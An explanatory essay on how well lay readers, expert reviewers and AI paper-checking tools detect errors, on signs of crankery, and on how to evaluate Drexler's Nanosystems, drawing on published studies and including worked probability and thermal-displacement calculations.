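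Readers notice an error more easily when it looks out of place. *Don't blink* describes an experiment in which 90 physicians read a radiology report containing a line that didn't belong. Only 22% noticed the line when it came from an eye examination, compared with 75% when it was a quotation from a television show. The faculty did not do significantly better than the trainees. Almost nothing in a chemistry chapter looks out of place to a reader without training in chemistry.

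All of these experiments tested people with at least some training in the subject. Psychologists have mostly studied how confident untrained readers are, and these readers tend to be too confident. *The Seduction of Easiness* (Scharrer et al., 2012) found that lay people relied more on their own judgement of a scientific claim after reading an easy text about it than after reading a hard one. *When Science Becomes Too Easy* (Scharrer et al., 2017) repeated the test with real articles. After reading articles written for the public, people agreed more with the claims, felt surer of their judgement and were less interested in consulting an expert than after reading articles written for specialists. The easier articles had not given them the knowledge needed to judge the claims.

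Rozenblit and Keil (2002), in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, asked people to rate how well they understood devices such as zips, locks and flush toilets. People lowered their ratings after trying to write out, step by step, how some of the devices worked. They were much less prone to overrate their knowledge of plain facts, such as the names of capital cities. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth, and found it stronger for devices with many visible parts. They suggested that people mistake being able to see how a device is put together for knowing how it works.

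A book of engineering drawings seems well suited to producing this illusion. Overconfidence makes the accountant overestimate her detection rate without lowering the rate itself, so she will give too much weight to having found nothing wrong. Rozenblit and Keil's procedure is also an easy remedy. Before deciding how much her reading was worth, she could close the book and write down how the machine would pick up a molecule, hold it in place and let go of it, counting any step she can't fill in as unchecked.

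### AI checkers

A lay reader can now ask an AI system to look for the errors she would miss. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) introduced SPOT, an early test of such systems that uses real papers with errors that their authors had acknowledged or that had led to retraction. The best model at the time found 21.1% of the errors.

A year later, in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on 29 of SPOT's errors, all in equations or proofs in mathematics and computer science. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% in a single reading. Google's checking tool, which divides a paper into segments and uses more computing on the difficult ones, found 89.7%. In one paper on Banach spaces, Gemini accepted a false claim in its single reading, while the tool built a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem.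 Some of the improvement since 2025 comes from easier marking, because Jayaram and colleagues accepted any logically equivalent description of an error, while the original test required matching keywords.

Other researchers have planted errors for AI systems to find, as the medical journals did for their reviewers. They all tested models that are now outdated, so current systems probably do better.

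- Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, used papers from eight fields. The best system caught 71.6% of the errors, and six models together caught 83.3%.
- Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93.
- Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 papers. The best system caught 70.6% of those in astrophysics and 81.1% of those in machine learning.

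These rates are more than twice those of the *BMJ*'s reviewers, although the papers and errors were different. The best system in Litvak's test cost only about 30 cents a paper.

The share of errors found depends heavily on the model and its instructions. Zubeldia and colleagues gave three leading models a one-sentence request for a referee's report, roughly what a lay reader would type. On the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. With 978 lines of instructions, Gemini found 37.3%. The same model found more than half of the proof errors in Jayaram and colleagues' study, so a published detection rate is a poor predictor of how a checker will do on a different text with a different request.

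#### False alarms

A checker is of little use to a lay reader if she can't tell its real discoveries from its mistakes. Zubeldia and colleagues also ran their systems on copies of the papers with no planted errors. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the complaints about these copies were clearly false, but among complaints about mathematics, 30% were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. Some authors tried Google's tool on their own manuscripts before submitting them to two computer science conferences. Of those who answered the survey, only 56% at one conference and 65% at the other said its feedback was mostly or entirely factual.

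Running a checker many times adds to the complaints that someone has to sort through. Jayaram and colleagues imagine a model that lists ten possible problems each time it reads a paper and has a 10% chance of finding the critical one. After ten runs, somebody has to sort through about a hundred complaints to find one that matters.

False alarms can outnumber real finds when real faults are rare. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of tools that look for invented citations, assumes that 2% of the citations in submitted papers are invented. At that rate, more than 19 in 20 of some tools' flags are false. Suppose a tool catches 18 of the 20 invented citations in a list of 1,000 but also flags 40% of the 980 genuine ones. Of its 410 flags, 392 will be wrong. *sciwrite-lint* (2026) describes a checker that found 67 of 68 planted errors in citations and cross-references. When it ran in full on real papers,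 an AI judge rated 60% of a sample of its findings false and 14% true, mainly because of problems matching references by title.

#### What a lay reader would get from one

If the accountant gave her book to one of these systems, she would get a long list of complaints. The best system in Litvak's test made about 50 comments per paper. The checker that Zubeldia and colleagues built made about seven per copy even when no errors had been planted, and their judges considered very few of those clearly false. Almost every real text contains some errors, so a checker will hardly ever find nothing wrong with a book. She has to ask whether it found anything that would invalidate the conclusion.

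She can settle some of the complaints herself. If the checker flags a number, she can redo the sum, and if it flags a claim about a source, she can look the source up. She can't settle a dispute about a derivation in quantum mechanics, and the checkers raise the most false alarms in mathematics. On those points she would be deferring to the checker instead of the author.

Comparing the number of complaints across books may be more useful to her than the individual complaints. Nguyen and colleagues compared well-received and poorly received machine-learning papers in pairs. Their best system made more comments on the poorly received paper in 83% of pairs. Reviewers' scores, citations and prizes are imperfect measures of quality and don't show that a paper is true. Still, if her book drew many more serious complaints per chapter than a respected textbook did, she would have some reason to worry.

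Checkers have particular trouble noticing what an author leaves out. In Litvak's test, all seven errors that no system caught were omissions. For example, he deleted one paper's statement that the authors had reported all their measures, and no system flagged that it was missing. The "black boxes" that Richard Jones saw in Drexler's proposal are also omissions.

A checker can find some hidden faults by looking beyond the text. In astrophysics, the one system that had to fetch and read the cited papers caught 47% of planted citation errors, and no other system caught more than 27%. But a checker can fetch only published work, so it can't find the result of an experiment that nobody has done. It may also miss invented data if the author has kept the numbers consistent.

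### What a pass is worth at these rates

The accountant's likelihood ratio of 1.12 came from an assumed detection rate of 0.3. That is about what the *BMJ*'s reviewers achieved, which makes it generous for someone reading outside her field. The calculation also assumed that she imagines errors in 5% of true claims but in no false ones. If she is equally likely to imagine them in both, they cancel out. With no visible cranks, the ratio for a pass is then:

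P(pass | true) / P(pass | false) = 1 / (1 − vd)

As before, v is the share of false claims whose fault is visible in the text, and d is the detection rate. The table uses a 10% prior, and a pass means the reader found no fatal error.

| Reader | d | Ratio if v = 0.5 | Probability after a pass | Ratio if v = 0.9 | Probability after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cole and colleagues' readers | 0.05 | 1.03 | 10% | 1.05 | 10% |
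| *BMJ* reviewers | 0.3 | 1.18 | 12% | 1.37 | 13% |
| Good AI checker, planted errors | 0.7 | 1.54 | 15% | 2.70 | 23% |
| Google's tool, errors in proofs | 0.9 | 1.82 | 17% | 5.26 | 37% |

The first row may underestimate her chance of noticing a problem, because a bad text usually has more than one fault and she needs to notice only one. But 38% of the readers in Cole and colleagues' study found at least one discrepancy, and with that figure and v at 0.5, the ratio is still only 1.23.

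The table omits false alarms because they mostly reduce how informative a failed check is. If the checker with a detection rate of 0.7 and v at 0.5 wrongly reports a fatal error in 5% of texts, its report of one lowers the probability that the claim is true from 10% to 1.4%. At 30%, the probability falls only to about 6%, and many more sound texts fail the check. None of these tests measured how often a checker wrongly declares a sound argument fatally flawed, and a lay reader would need to know that before acting on its verdict.

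The figures for human readers come from medicine, and mostly from short papers. Cole and colleagues' readers typically took 20 minutes. The accountant has a whole winter, but she has five hundred pages to search and can't follow some of them. The AI tests also used papers, and Zubeldia and colleagues excluded any longer than 20 pages. A book about a machine nobody has built may also go wrong in ways that a clinical trial doesn't.

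Even a perfect reader can't raise the ratio above 1 / (1 − v), which is 2 if v is 0.5 and 10 if v is 0.9. The experimenters planted errors in the text or deleted something from it, so we can learn a good deal about d from their results but almost nothing about v.

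## What looking like a crank, or not, reveals

The accountant also decided from her author's careful, calm manner that he wasn't a crank. How much she learned from this depends on how many mistaken authors look like cranks (c in the formula) and how many sound authors do. Most of what we know about either comes from people who receive many manuscripts and have written down the warning signs they use.

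### The lists

In his 1952 book *In the Name of Science*, the American writer Martin Gardner gave an early list of five traits that cranks tend to share. He also thought they worked in almost total isolation from other researchers. John Baez's *The Crackpot Index* (1998) is a half-joking scoring system for "potentially revolutionary contributions to physics". Baez, a mathematical physicist, had learned to spot the signs of a crank while moderating an internet discussion group about physics research.

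In January 2008, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked in *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong* how to decide in ten minutes whether a claimed solution to a famous problem is worth reading. He ignored the author's identity and used only what a reader can infer from the text.

The lists mix signs of manner, which concern how the author writes and behaves, with signs of substance, which concern how the argument fits with what people in the field already know.

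| List | Signs of manner | Signs of substance |
|---|---|---|
| Gardner | Thinks himself a genius and his colleagues fools; complains of persecution; coins his own jargon | Works in isolation; attacks the best-established theories |
| Baez | Comparing oneself to Galileo (40 points); alleging a conspiracy (40); suggesting one deserves a Nobel prize (20) | Making no testable predictions (50 points); contradicting a real experiment with a thought experiment (5); repeating a false statement after careful correction (5) |
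| Aaronson | Doesn't use TeX, the standard typesetting program; dwells on "deep philosophical implications" | Ignores a known impossibility result; uses an argument that would also prove something false; doesn't build on earlier work |

Baez gives most of his points for an author's manner. An author who compares himself to Galileo scores as much as one who makes forty statements that physicists agree are false. This suits a moderator, who can notice Galileo's name in seconds but might need an hour to refute a calculation. Every author starts at minus five, so someone with a sound but unorthodox theory can make five widely rejected statements without scoring above zero.

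### Why substance counts for more

A sign that an author is a crank is useful if mistaken authors show it much more often than sound ones. Complaints of persecution are a rather poor sign by this measure, because editors turn away many outsiders without reading them closely, and an outsider who is right may have good reason to complain. Grandiosity depends partly on temperament, so sound authors can show it too. An author can also remove both from a manuscript in an afternoon without changing the argument.

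An author can't edit away a conflict with a known result so easily. One of Aaronson's examples concerns 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula whose clauses have three parts. Many people have tried to prove that the time needed to solve it grows exponentially with the length of the formula. In 2SAT the clauses have only two parts, and computers can solve it quickly. If an author's argument about 3SAT also works for 2SAT, it would prove that 2SAT takes exponential time, which is false, so the argument must contain a mistake even if nobody has found it.

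One of Aaronson's readers recalled reviewing a paper with this problem. The author replied that his key lemma didn't hold for 2SAT, because 2SAT has a fast algorithm. He had exempted this simple case because he already knew the answer, not because he had found a step of his argument that failed there.

A check against known results can therefore make up for a low detection rate, since the reader doesn't have to locate the error. Aaronson once spent four months proving a limit on what a certain kind of algorithm can do. Once or twice afterwards, he could reject a paper without reading it because it violated the limit. Such a conflict is conclusive in mathematics but less so in engineering, where most known limits hold only under certain conditions. An author may have a good reason to think that a limit doesn't apply to his machine, but it is worrying if he never mentions it.

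An author who passes these tests has shown more than one who only sounds modest, because he needs to know the field to pass them. Unfortunately, the reader also needs to know the field to judge whether he has passed. In 2002 three Indian computer scientists proved that a computer can quickly test whether a number is prime. One commenter on Aaronson's post thought that their paper, which is correct, failed three of the ten signs because it had no new idea, didn't build on earlier work and used techniques too weak for the problem. Aaronson disagreed, since he had seen a big new idea in it and a reason nobody had thought of it sooner.

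Aaronson considers the last of those signs the hardest to apply but often decisive. He compares it to being driven around Boston blindfolded for twenty minutes and then being told you are in Beijing. You may see Chinese signs and pagoda roofs, but you know you haven't crossed an ocean. The accountant doesn't know enough quantum chemistry to make that kind of judgment.

She can still check for a few signs of substance by reading alone. She can see whether the author explains why earlier attempts failed and how his approach gets around the difficulty, a check Aaronson later added as an eleventh sign. She can compare the opening with the conclusion, since Aaronson distrusts papers that promise a proof and end with phrases like "seems to work". She can also check whether the author tries his method on a simple case with a known answer. If he never does, she might ask a chemist whether he could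 have.

### Sound outsiders and mistaken insiders

Aaronson worries that readers who are too strict may turn away another Srinivasa Ramanujan, while those who are too lenient may spend their lives proofreading crackpots' work.

Ramanujan was a clerk in Madras without a degree when he wrote to the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy in 1913. His unsolicited letter contained pages of formulas with almost no proofs, and some of its claims about prime numbers were wrong. Two other Cambridge mathematicians had already declined to help him. Hardy judged him by the formulas. He recognised some, proved others with effort, and thought the strangest ones must be true because nobody would have had the imagination to invent them. He could do this because he was one of the best people in the world to judge that kind of formula, whereas the accountant could have judged only the manner of the letter.

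Sound work can also show the superficial signs of a crank. Aaronson estimates that the TeX test catches at least 60% of wrong breakthrough claims, but he names David Deutsch and Lov Grover, two pioneers of quantum computing, as exceptions.

Experts who make mistakes are much more common than outsiders who look like cranks but are right. Aaronson wrote his list after a mathematician announced a fast method for graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks have the same structure. Three people commented that the paper looked good, but it contained a flaw and the mathematician withdrew his claim. Aaronson describes him as a serious mathematician with an interesting approach, and adds that similar things have happened to most researchers, himself included. *Quick tests for checking whether a new math result is plausible* (2011) gives two more cases. Vinay Deolalikar's attempt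 at P versus NP, the most famous problem in computer science, had fundamental flaws. The mathematician Gerhard Opfer announced a proof of the Collatz conjecture, a puzzle about repeatedly halving even numbers and tripling odd ones, but his proof also appeared to be unsound.

The graph isomorphism case suggests that a reader can better tell an honest mistake from crankery by how the author responds when someone points out an error. Aaronson praises the mathematician for withdrawing his claim at once. Baez adds points for each false statement that an author keeps making after careful correction. But the reader can use this test only after a competent person has found an error in the work. It also tells her more about the author than about his claim, which by then has a known error.

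#### Sorting a pile

An author's manner is still useful for sorting a pile of unsolicited manuscripts. Suppose an editor receives 1,000, of which ten are sound, and that 80% of the mistaken authors look like cranks, as do 10% of the sound ones. If she rejects everyone who looks like a crank, she throws out 792 mistaken manuscripts and one sound one. That leaves her 207 to read, including nine sound ones.

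The filter cut her work by four-fifths but excluded one good manuscript. Each remaining manuscript has only about a 4% chance of being sound, so she still has little reason to believe any of them. She doesn't mind, because she was using the filter only to decide what to read.

Among people who hold research posts and publish, the same signs hardly distinguish those who are right from those who are wrong. Graduate schools teach all their students, including those who will later be wrong, to cite earlier work, hedge their claims and reply politely to referees. If 2% of mistaken professors and 1% of sound ones look like cranks, learning that a professor doesn't look like one raises the probability that he is right from 10% to 10.1%. If he does look like one, which is rare, the probability falls to about 5%. The accountant's author has an engineering training and writes like an engineer, so she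 learns very little from his good manners.

### Experiments on manner and belief

In 1973 Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly reported a test of whether a speaker's convincing manner can keep an audience from noticing flaws in a lecture. They hired a distinguished-looking actor, called him Dr Myron L. Fox, and introduced him as an authority on applying mathematics to human behaviour. He lectured on game theory and the education of doctors. Knight (1977) explains in *The Dr. Fox Effect* that the researchers had deliberately filled the lecture with contradictions and references to unrelated topics.

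Three audiences, which included psychiatrists, psychologists and educators, rated Dr. Fox very favourably. They totalled 55 people, according to Futility Closet's *The Dr. Fox Effect* (2019). Nobody realised he was an impostor, and nine people said they had read his publications.

Later researchers disagreed about what this meant. In 1976 Reed Williams and John Ware varied how much a lecture covered and how expressively the lecturer delivered it. Knight reports that when the delivery was flat, students were less satisfied with lectures that covered little. When the delivery was lively, their ratings didn't reflect how much the lecture had covered or how much they had learned.

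Marsh and Ware (1981), in *Effects of expressiveness, content coverage, and incentive on multidimensional student rating scales*, reanalysed two studies and separated students' ratings of the lecturer into five factors. When students' incentives were most like those in a real class, a lively delivery raised only their ratings of his enthusiasm. Their ratings of his knowledge depended on how much the lecture covered.

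Peer and Babad (2014), in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, showed the original film to several groups of students. According to Kurtz (2014), in *Reevaluating 'Dr. Fox Effect,' Study Finds Students Can Spot a Nonsensical Lesson*, Peer and Babad removed the introduction that presented Fox as a world expert, reversed the wording of the questions and tried the lecture on graduate students who had studied game theory. All the groups still rated him favourably, but when asked whether they had learned anything, almost all the students said no.

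These results suggest that the accountant should ask herself what she learned from the book, since she could have a good general impression of its author even if the book were empty. This question is less useful when a book is mostly correct. Fox's listeners had nothing to report because his lecture had no real content, but someone who reads five hundred pages of sound textbook chemistry with one false premise will rightly say she learned a great deal.

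Lay readers may also give an author credit for material they don't understand. In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) showed 200 people with postgraduate degrees the abstracts of two published papers, one on food-sharing and one on the job prospects of former prisoners. He added a sentence to the end of one abstract, taken from an unrelated paper about reaction times, with an equation that made no sense there. The participants rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100.

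On average, the abstract with the meaningless equation scored 4.7 points higher. The advantage was 6.6 points among people with degrees in the humanities or social sciences and 13.9 among the 31 people with degrees in other subjects, such as education. People with degrees in mathematics, science or technology rated the abstract with the equation 1.3 points lower, a difference that could easily be chance. The effect was at least as strong among people who had read more than a hundred research reports as among those who had read between ten and a hundred.

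The overall effect is modest, and the participants spent only about five minutes on the task. They also rated quality rather than whether they believed the findings. Eriksson points out that something other than mathematical training might explain the difference between the groups. Still, the accountant should be wary of her two chapters of quantum chemistry, which may have raised her opinion of the book because she couldn't follow them.

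Irrelevant neuroscience has a similar effect. In a 2008 study that Eriksson describes, Deena Weisberg and colleagues added it to explanations of psychological phenomena. Non-experts found the explanations more satisfying with the neuroscience, but neuroscience experts found them no better and sometimes worse. In *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing* (2015), Diego Fernandez-Duque and colleagues found the effect again among college students. Pictures of brains seem to matter much less. Robert Michael and colleagues ran ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people for *On the (Non)Persuasive Power of a Brain Image* (2013) and concluded that the pictures have little or no influence.

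### What AI writing has changed

Writing like a professional used to take years of practice, so a manuscript's prose was weak evidence that its author knew the subject. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether this still holds in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*. They collected 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from 2018 to mid-2024. They estimated from each abstract whether the author had used a language model, and scored the writing's complexity by sentence and word length. As a rough measure of quality, they checked whether the preprints posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

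More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers with no sign of AI help, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. Kusumegi and colleagues found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference.

The study gives a reader good reason to stop treating elaborate prose as a point in an author's favour. The accountant can ignore this if her book dates from 1992, as *Nanosystems* does, but not for anything written recently. The study doesn't show that AI help makes papers worse. Kusumegi and colleagues accept that their detector almost certainly misses authors who heavily edit a model's text, so the papers it catches may come from less careful users. Some reviewers may also have recognised AI prose and marked it down. Publication is an imperfect measure of quality, and the models of 2023 and early 2024 were much weaker than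 today's.

AI help probably weakens most signs of manner in the same way, because a chatbot can typeset a paper in TeX, supply references and remove the comparison with Einstein. In *What's so wrong with everyone and anyone publishing "research"?*, Mark Hahnel (2026) recalls worrying in 2025 about people who presented chatbot conversations as papers and put them in research repositories. The pressure on repositories continued in 2026, and on 1 October arXiv, the main repository for physics preprints, limited each person to two new submissions a month while it adapted its moderation.

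4gravitons (2026), a former physicist who now writes about science, describes the same trend in *Showing Me Your Amateur Breakthrough Is Evidence That It's Wrong*. After publishing an article about using AI on a serious physics problem, 4gravitons heard from readers who believed they had achieved something even more impressive with AI, which journals and arXiv's moderators wouldn't acknowledge. 4gravitons treats their choice of recipient as evidence against them. Only a few specialists can judge any given idea in physics, and anyone who reads papers on the subject knows who they are. An amateur who writes to a journalist instead probably hasn't read the papers, and so can't tell whether the chatbot's work makes sense.

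Ramanujan passes this test, since he wrote to Hardy about a statement in one of Hardy's own books. The test may become less reliable, however, because a chatbot can also suggest whom to write to.

A reader also can't assume that physics done by a chatbot is wrong. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, describes a test that the physicist Suvrat Raju built from his colleagues' unpublished results. Each problem takes a leading physicist about a day. In September 2026 the best models solved about 60% of them, and GPT-6 Astra later solved nearly 90%. But the physicists had chosen well-posed questions whose answers they already knew. An amateur has to choose the question too, and if it rests on a misunderstanding, a capable model may do a long, correct calculation that has no bearing on the real world.

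#### The STOC rules

Theoretical computer scientists now have to deal with authors who may be right without understanding why. Feige (2026), in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, reports that work done almost entirely by AI and as good as papers at major conferences is becoming more common. One of those conferences, the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), adopted experimental rules for its 2027 meeting. *Explaining the New Policies* says STOC did this because AI has made it much easier to produce papers that solve important open problems, even for people who don't understand the problem or why anyone studies it.

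The committee feared a flood of submissions, many of them mediocre, and talks by speakers who couldn't answer basic questions about their own papers. STOC had received about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years, and the committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027. The STOC list of submissions eventually showed 1,665. Each of the main rules has its own purpose:

- An author may submit at most five papers, so that the committee has time to discuss them properly.
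- Authors give their names, because they should be willing to stand behind their work.
- The organisers post every submission publicly, which discourages unfinished drafts and lets reviewers use AI tools without breaking confidentiality.
- At least one author explains each paper in a video, to show that the authors understand it.

Everyone may use AI, but the committee expects people to say how they used it.

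STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require the speaker to be a visible human author, who should spend 20 to 30 minutes on the main ideas, the difficulties and how the proof overcomes them. Polish doesn't count, but reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits, even if the proof is correct. That makes sense for a conference, where people come to hear talks and ask questions, but it would be a strange way to decide whether a theorem is true.

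A talk is harder to fake than a page of prose if the audience knows the subject. Dr Fox's answers to questions after his lecture on game theory satisfied his listeners, but they were psychiatrists and educators. STOC's videos go to specialists in the field, who are much more likely to notice when a speaker doesn't understand his own proof. If the accountant watched one, she would mainly learn whether the author was a fluent speaker.

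## Drexler's Nanosystems: what it claims and what readers could check

Suppose now that the accountant's book is *Nanosystems*. Drexler had been working towards it for more than a decade. In the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Drexler (1981) argued that the molecular machinery in living cells shows that people could make complex molecular machines. Much of that machinery consists of proteins, which are long chains that fold into working shapes. Nobody could then reliably predict how a natural chain would fold, but Drexler thought it would be much easier to design a chain that folds in a chosen way, because a designer can pick chains whose behaviour is easy to predict. In 1988 he reported that protein design had made substantial progress compared with prediction. He was judging his own forecast, but Goldman would want a novice to look for early forecasts like this one.

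Drexler reached a wider public with *Engines of Creation* (1986). He proposed that protein machines, which he described as lumpy and unusually flexible, could lead to molecular assemblers, devices that build structures by positioning reactive molecules. According to MIT Technology Review, he predicted that this would happen within a few decades. Some critics thought he was promising a machine that could make anything. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), Freitas and Merkle reply that the phrase "universal assembler" appears only in a section heading, and that Drexler wrote that assemblers could not build everything that could exist.

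*Nanosystems* grew out of Drexler's doctoral thesis at MIT, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (1991), which the artificial intelligence pioneer Marvin Minsky supervised. In an interview with Open Philanthropy, *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler* (2015), Drexler said he had tried to hold *Nanosystems* to a more conservative standard of proof than *Engines of Creation* and to cover a narrower range of possibilities, with fewer materials and products. The book's sixteen chapters include quantum mechanics, radiation damage, bearings, motors, mechanical computers and factory design.

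This range makes Drexler's credentials hard to judge. MIT awarded his doctorate through its Department of Architecture, and a commenter on *For FAI*, a 2013 discussion on the LessWrong forum, called the degree "fishy". But no department of science or engineering covered all those subjects either. In Rintamaki's summary of the preface, the proposal looks wrong to a pure chemist or a pure mechanical engineer but works when considered as a whole. That may be true, but it also gives lay readers a reason to discount the specialists most likely to find a mistake.

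### The proposal step by step

Drexler later called the technology atomically precise manufacturing. It differs from ordinary chemistry in how molecules meet. A chemist mixes them in a liquid, where they drift about and collide at random, and chooses conditions that favour the reaction she wants. Drexler proposed machines that would carry each molecule to its place. A mature factory would work like this:

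1. Its bearings, gears and arms are made of diamond or similar solids, which are much stiffer than proteins.
2. Small devices pick simple molecules out of the raw material and hold them in known positions.
3. Other devices press a reactive molecule against a chosen site until a bond forms. Drexler called this mechanosynthesis. The machine can supply some of the energy for the reaction by pushing.
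4. All this happens in a vacuum, because reactive molecules would bond with any stray molecule they met.
5. Larger machines join the small pieces into bigger ones, and still larger machines join those. Drexler's design has ten stages and, as Freitas and Merkle describe it, makes a product weighing about a kilogram in about an hour.
6. The products can include machine parts, so a factory can make the parts for another factory.

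Drexler expected people to begin with biological molecules rather than diamond. He told Open Philanthropy that these first machines would assemble themselves in water and work like a tiny 3D printer. People would use them to build more capable machines, and eventually a dry factory made of hard materials.

He opened *Nanosystems* with a list of devices and capabilities that he considered physically possible. Open Philanthropy reproduces thirteen targets from it, including these:

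| Target | What it means |
|---|---|
| Position reactive molecules to about 0.1 nanometres | Slightly less than the width of an atom |
| More than 10⁶ operations per second per device | Each device makes over a million placements a second |
| Assemble 1 kg of products in under 10⁴ seconds | Under three hours |
| Components with a strength above 5 × 10¹⁰ pascals | About 25 times as strong as very strong steel |
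| Double the stock of manufacturing equipment in under 10⁴ seconds | A factory makes the equivalent of itself in under three hours |

The accountant can check whether some of these numbers are consistent. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. A device that places a million atoms a second places 10¹⁰ in 10⁴ seconds, so the factory needs about 5 × 10¹⁵ devices to place a kilogram in that time. Rintamaki puts the robot arm in *Nanosystems* at 4 million atoms. If each device were such an arm, they would weigh about 0.4 grams in total. The factory also needs power, cooling and a frame, but the speed target is not absurd if the arms work.

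This kind of checking catches mistakes. In his copy of the list, Rintamaki gives the strength in gigapascals instead of pascals, which makes it a billion times too high. Anyone who compared the two lists could find the error without knowing any chemistry.

### Exploratory engineering

Drexler named his method exploratory engineering, according to the Foresight Institute, a non-profit he co-founded. It means using known physics and wide safety margins to argue that a device nobody can yet build is possible. An exploratory engineer only needs to show that machines at least as good as his design are possible, not that a company could make one now at a reasonable price, as an ordinary engineer must. He can therefore use oversized parts and pessimistic figures wherever he lacks exact ones.

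In his interview with Open Philanthropy, Drexler gave the example of a conveyor that moves molecules, spaced one nanometre apart, at 10 centimetres a second, so that 100 million pass each second. He cut this figure to one million to allow for everything he had not worked out, and estimated that a factory a metre across could still make the parts for a copy of itself in about 1,000 seconds. Even if he were wrong by another factor of ten, making the parts would take less than three hours.

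Drexler's method works best on machines that nobody can test yet. As with proteins, the designer is free to choose the cases he can predict, and hard machines in a vacuum are easier to predict than soft ones in water. Drexler himself says that hard machines are simple to design but nobody can make them yet, while soft machines are difficult to design but fairly simple to make.

#### Can the arm hit the right atom?

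Atoms and molecules constantly jiggle with heat, and an arm that shakes too much will put its molecule in the wrong place. An encyclopedia article from AccessScience explains that at room temperature this shaking matters far more than quantum uncertainty. For an arm that behaves like a spring, the typical displacement of its tip, σ, is:

σ = √(kT / s)

Here T is the temperature in kelvins, s is the arm's stiffness in newtons per metre, and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature kT is about 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules. With a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, σ is 0.02 nanometres.

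On one face of a diamond crystal, neighbouring sites are about 0.25 nanometres apart. Suppose the arm succeeds if its tip is within half that distance of its target, and consider shaking in only one direction. The displacements follow a bell curve, so the accountant can look up how often the tip strays too far:

| Stiffness (newtons per metre) | Typical displacement (nanometres) | Chance of a miss | Misses at a million operations a second |
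|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.064 | 1 in 19 | About 52,000 a second |
| 5 | 0.029 | 1 in 71,000 | About 14 a second |
| 10 | 0.020 | 1 in 1.2 billion | One every 20 minutes |
| 20 | 0.014 | 1 in 3 × 10¹⁷ | One every 8,000 years |

Doubling the stiffness from 10 to 20 practically eliminates the problem. An exploratory engineer who can make the arm twice as stiff as it has to be, for example by doubling all its dimensions, has a safety margin and doesn't need to know the stiffness exactly. Thermal motion displaces a thin arm much more. Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, gives thermal displacements for diamond-like rods 10 nanometres long of about 0.01 nanometres if the rod is one nanometre wide and 0.1 nanometres if it is 0.3 nanometres wide.

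However, nobody should believe the figure of 8,000 years, because something the formula leaves out would cause a miss long before then. The same problem applies to the one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe that Ord and colleagues considered.

The accountant can find the formula in a textbook and redo the division. She still has to take the stiffness from Drexler and assume that the molecule reacts only as intended. She also has to assume that the atoms around the site stay where they are, which she would not have known to question. On many surfaces they don't, because atoms with unused bonds rearrange themselves. The physicist Philip Moriarty of the University of Nottingham, commenting on Soft Machines, thought Drexler had chosen well, since diamond covered with hydrogen is one of the few surfaces whose atoms stay suitably in place.

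### What a clean reading covered

Richard Jones answered "No" when asked whether *Nanosystems* contained obvious invalidating errors. On Soft Machines, he called it a carefully written book that reflected the science of its time well, and he thought its proposals did not obviously break physical laws. Moriarty agreed that the physics had no obvious flaws. Like the accountant, these two sceptical physicists found no obvious errors. Their judgement is stronger evidence than hers, but neither of them concluded that the factory would work.

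Jones had two reservations. The first was that Drexler had often made plausible estimates under considerable uncertainty, using the best tools available in 1992, and later research meant that parts of the picture needed revising. The second was about the "black boxes".

A reader can check an uncertain estimate by asking how wrong it might be and whether the conclusion would still hold, as the accountant did by changing the stiffness of the arm. But if the design leaves out a part, she has nothing to recalculate. Suppose a diagram shows a box that takes in one molecule and releases another, with the required speed and energy written beside it. Every number may be right, but the reader still doesn't know whether any arrangement of atoms would do the job.

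Not every box should count against Drexler. An engineer planning a bridge needn't design the bolts, because everyone knows that suitable bolts exist. A gap is harmless if people already have several ways to fill it, and serious if nobody has one. The accountant could list the boxes and ask a chemist, for each one, whether anything that exists does something similar. Ribosomes, the cell's protein-making machines, join molecules in a controlled order, but no stiff machine in nature does this in a vacuum.

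The route from soft machines to hard ones may be the biggest gap. Jones thought it remained unclear, and Drexler told Open Philanthropy that he had not written extensively about how to move from working in liquid to working without it. He suggested introducing mechanical transport while the machines are still in liquid, then using less liquid as convenient. A reader won't find a mistake in that suggestion, but carrying it out may take decades.

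Qualified readers also disagree about how much is missing. Jones worried that supporters underestimated strong surface forces and constant collisions with surrounding molecules, especially for devices working in ordinary conditions. Rintamaki thinks Drexler had already rigorously addressed similar criticisms from Jones's book. The formula supports Rintamaki on thermal shaking in a vacuum, provided the arms are as stiff as Drexler says. It doesn't settle the disagreement about machines that have to work in water, where Drexler expects the early devices to be too floppy to place small molecules accurately.

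#### How many people looked

If hundreds of experts had studied *Nanosystems* and found no fatal error, that would be much better evidence than one accountant's winter of study. But Moriarty believed that he and Jones were among a rather small minority of physicists who had read it. Most of the scientists at a recent workshop on nanoscale chemistry knew of Drexler's work only through the popular myth of "grey goo", tiny machines that consume the world while copying themselves.

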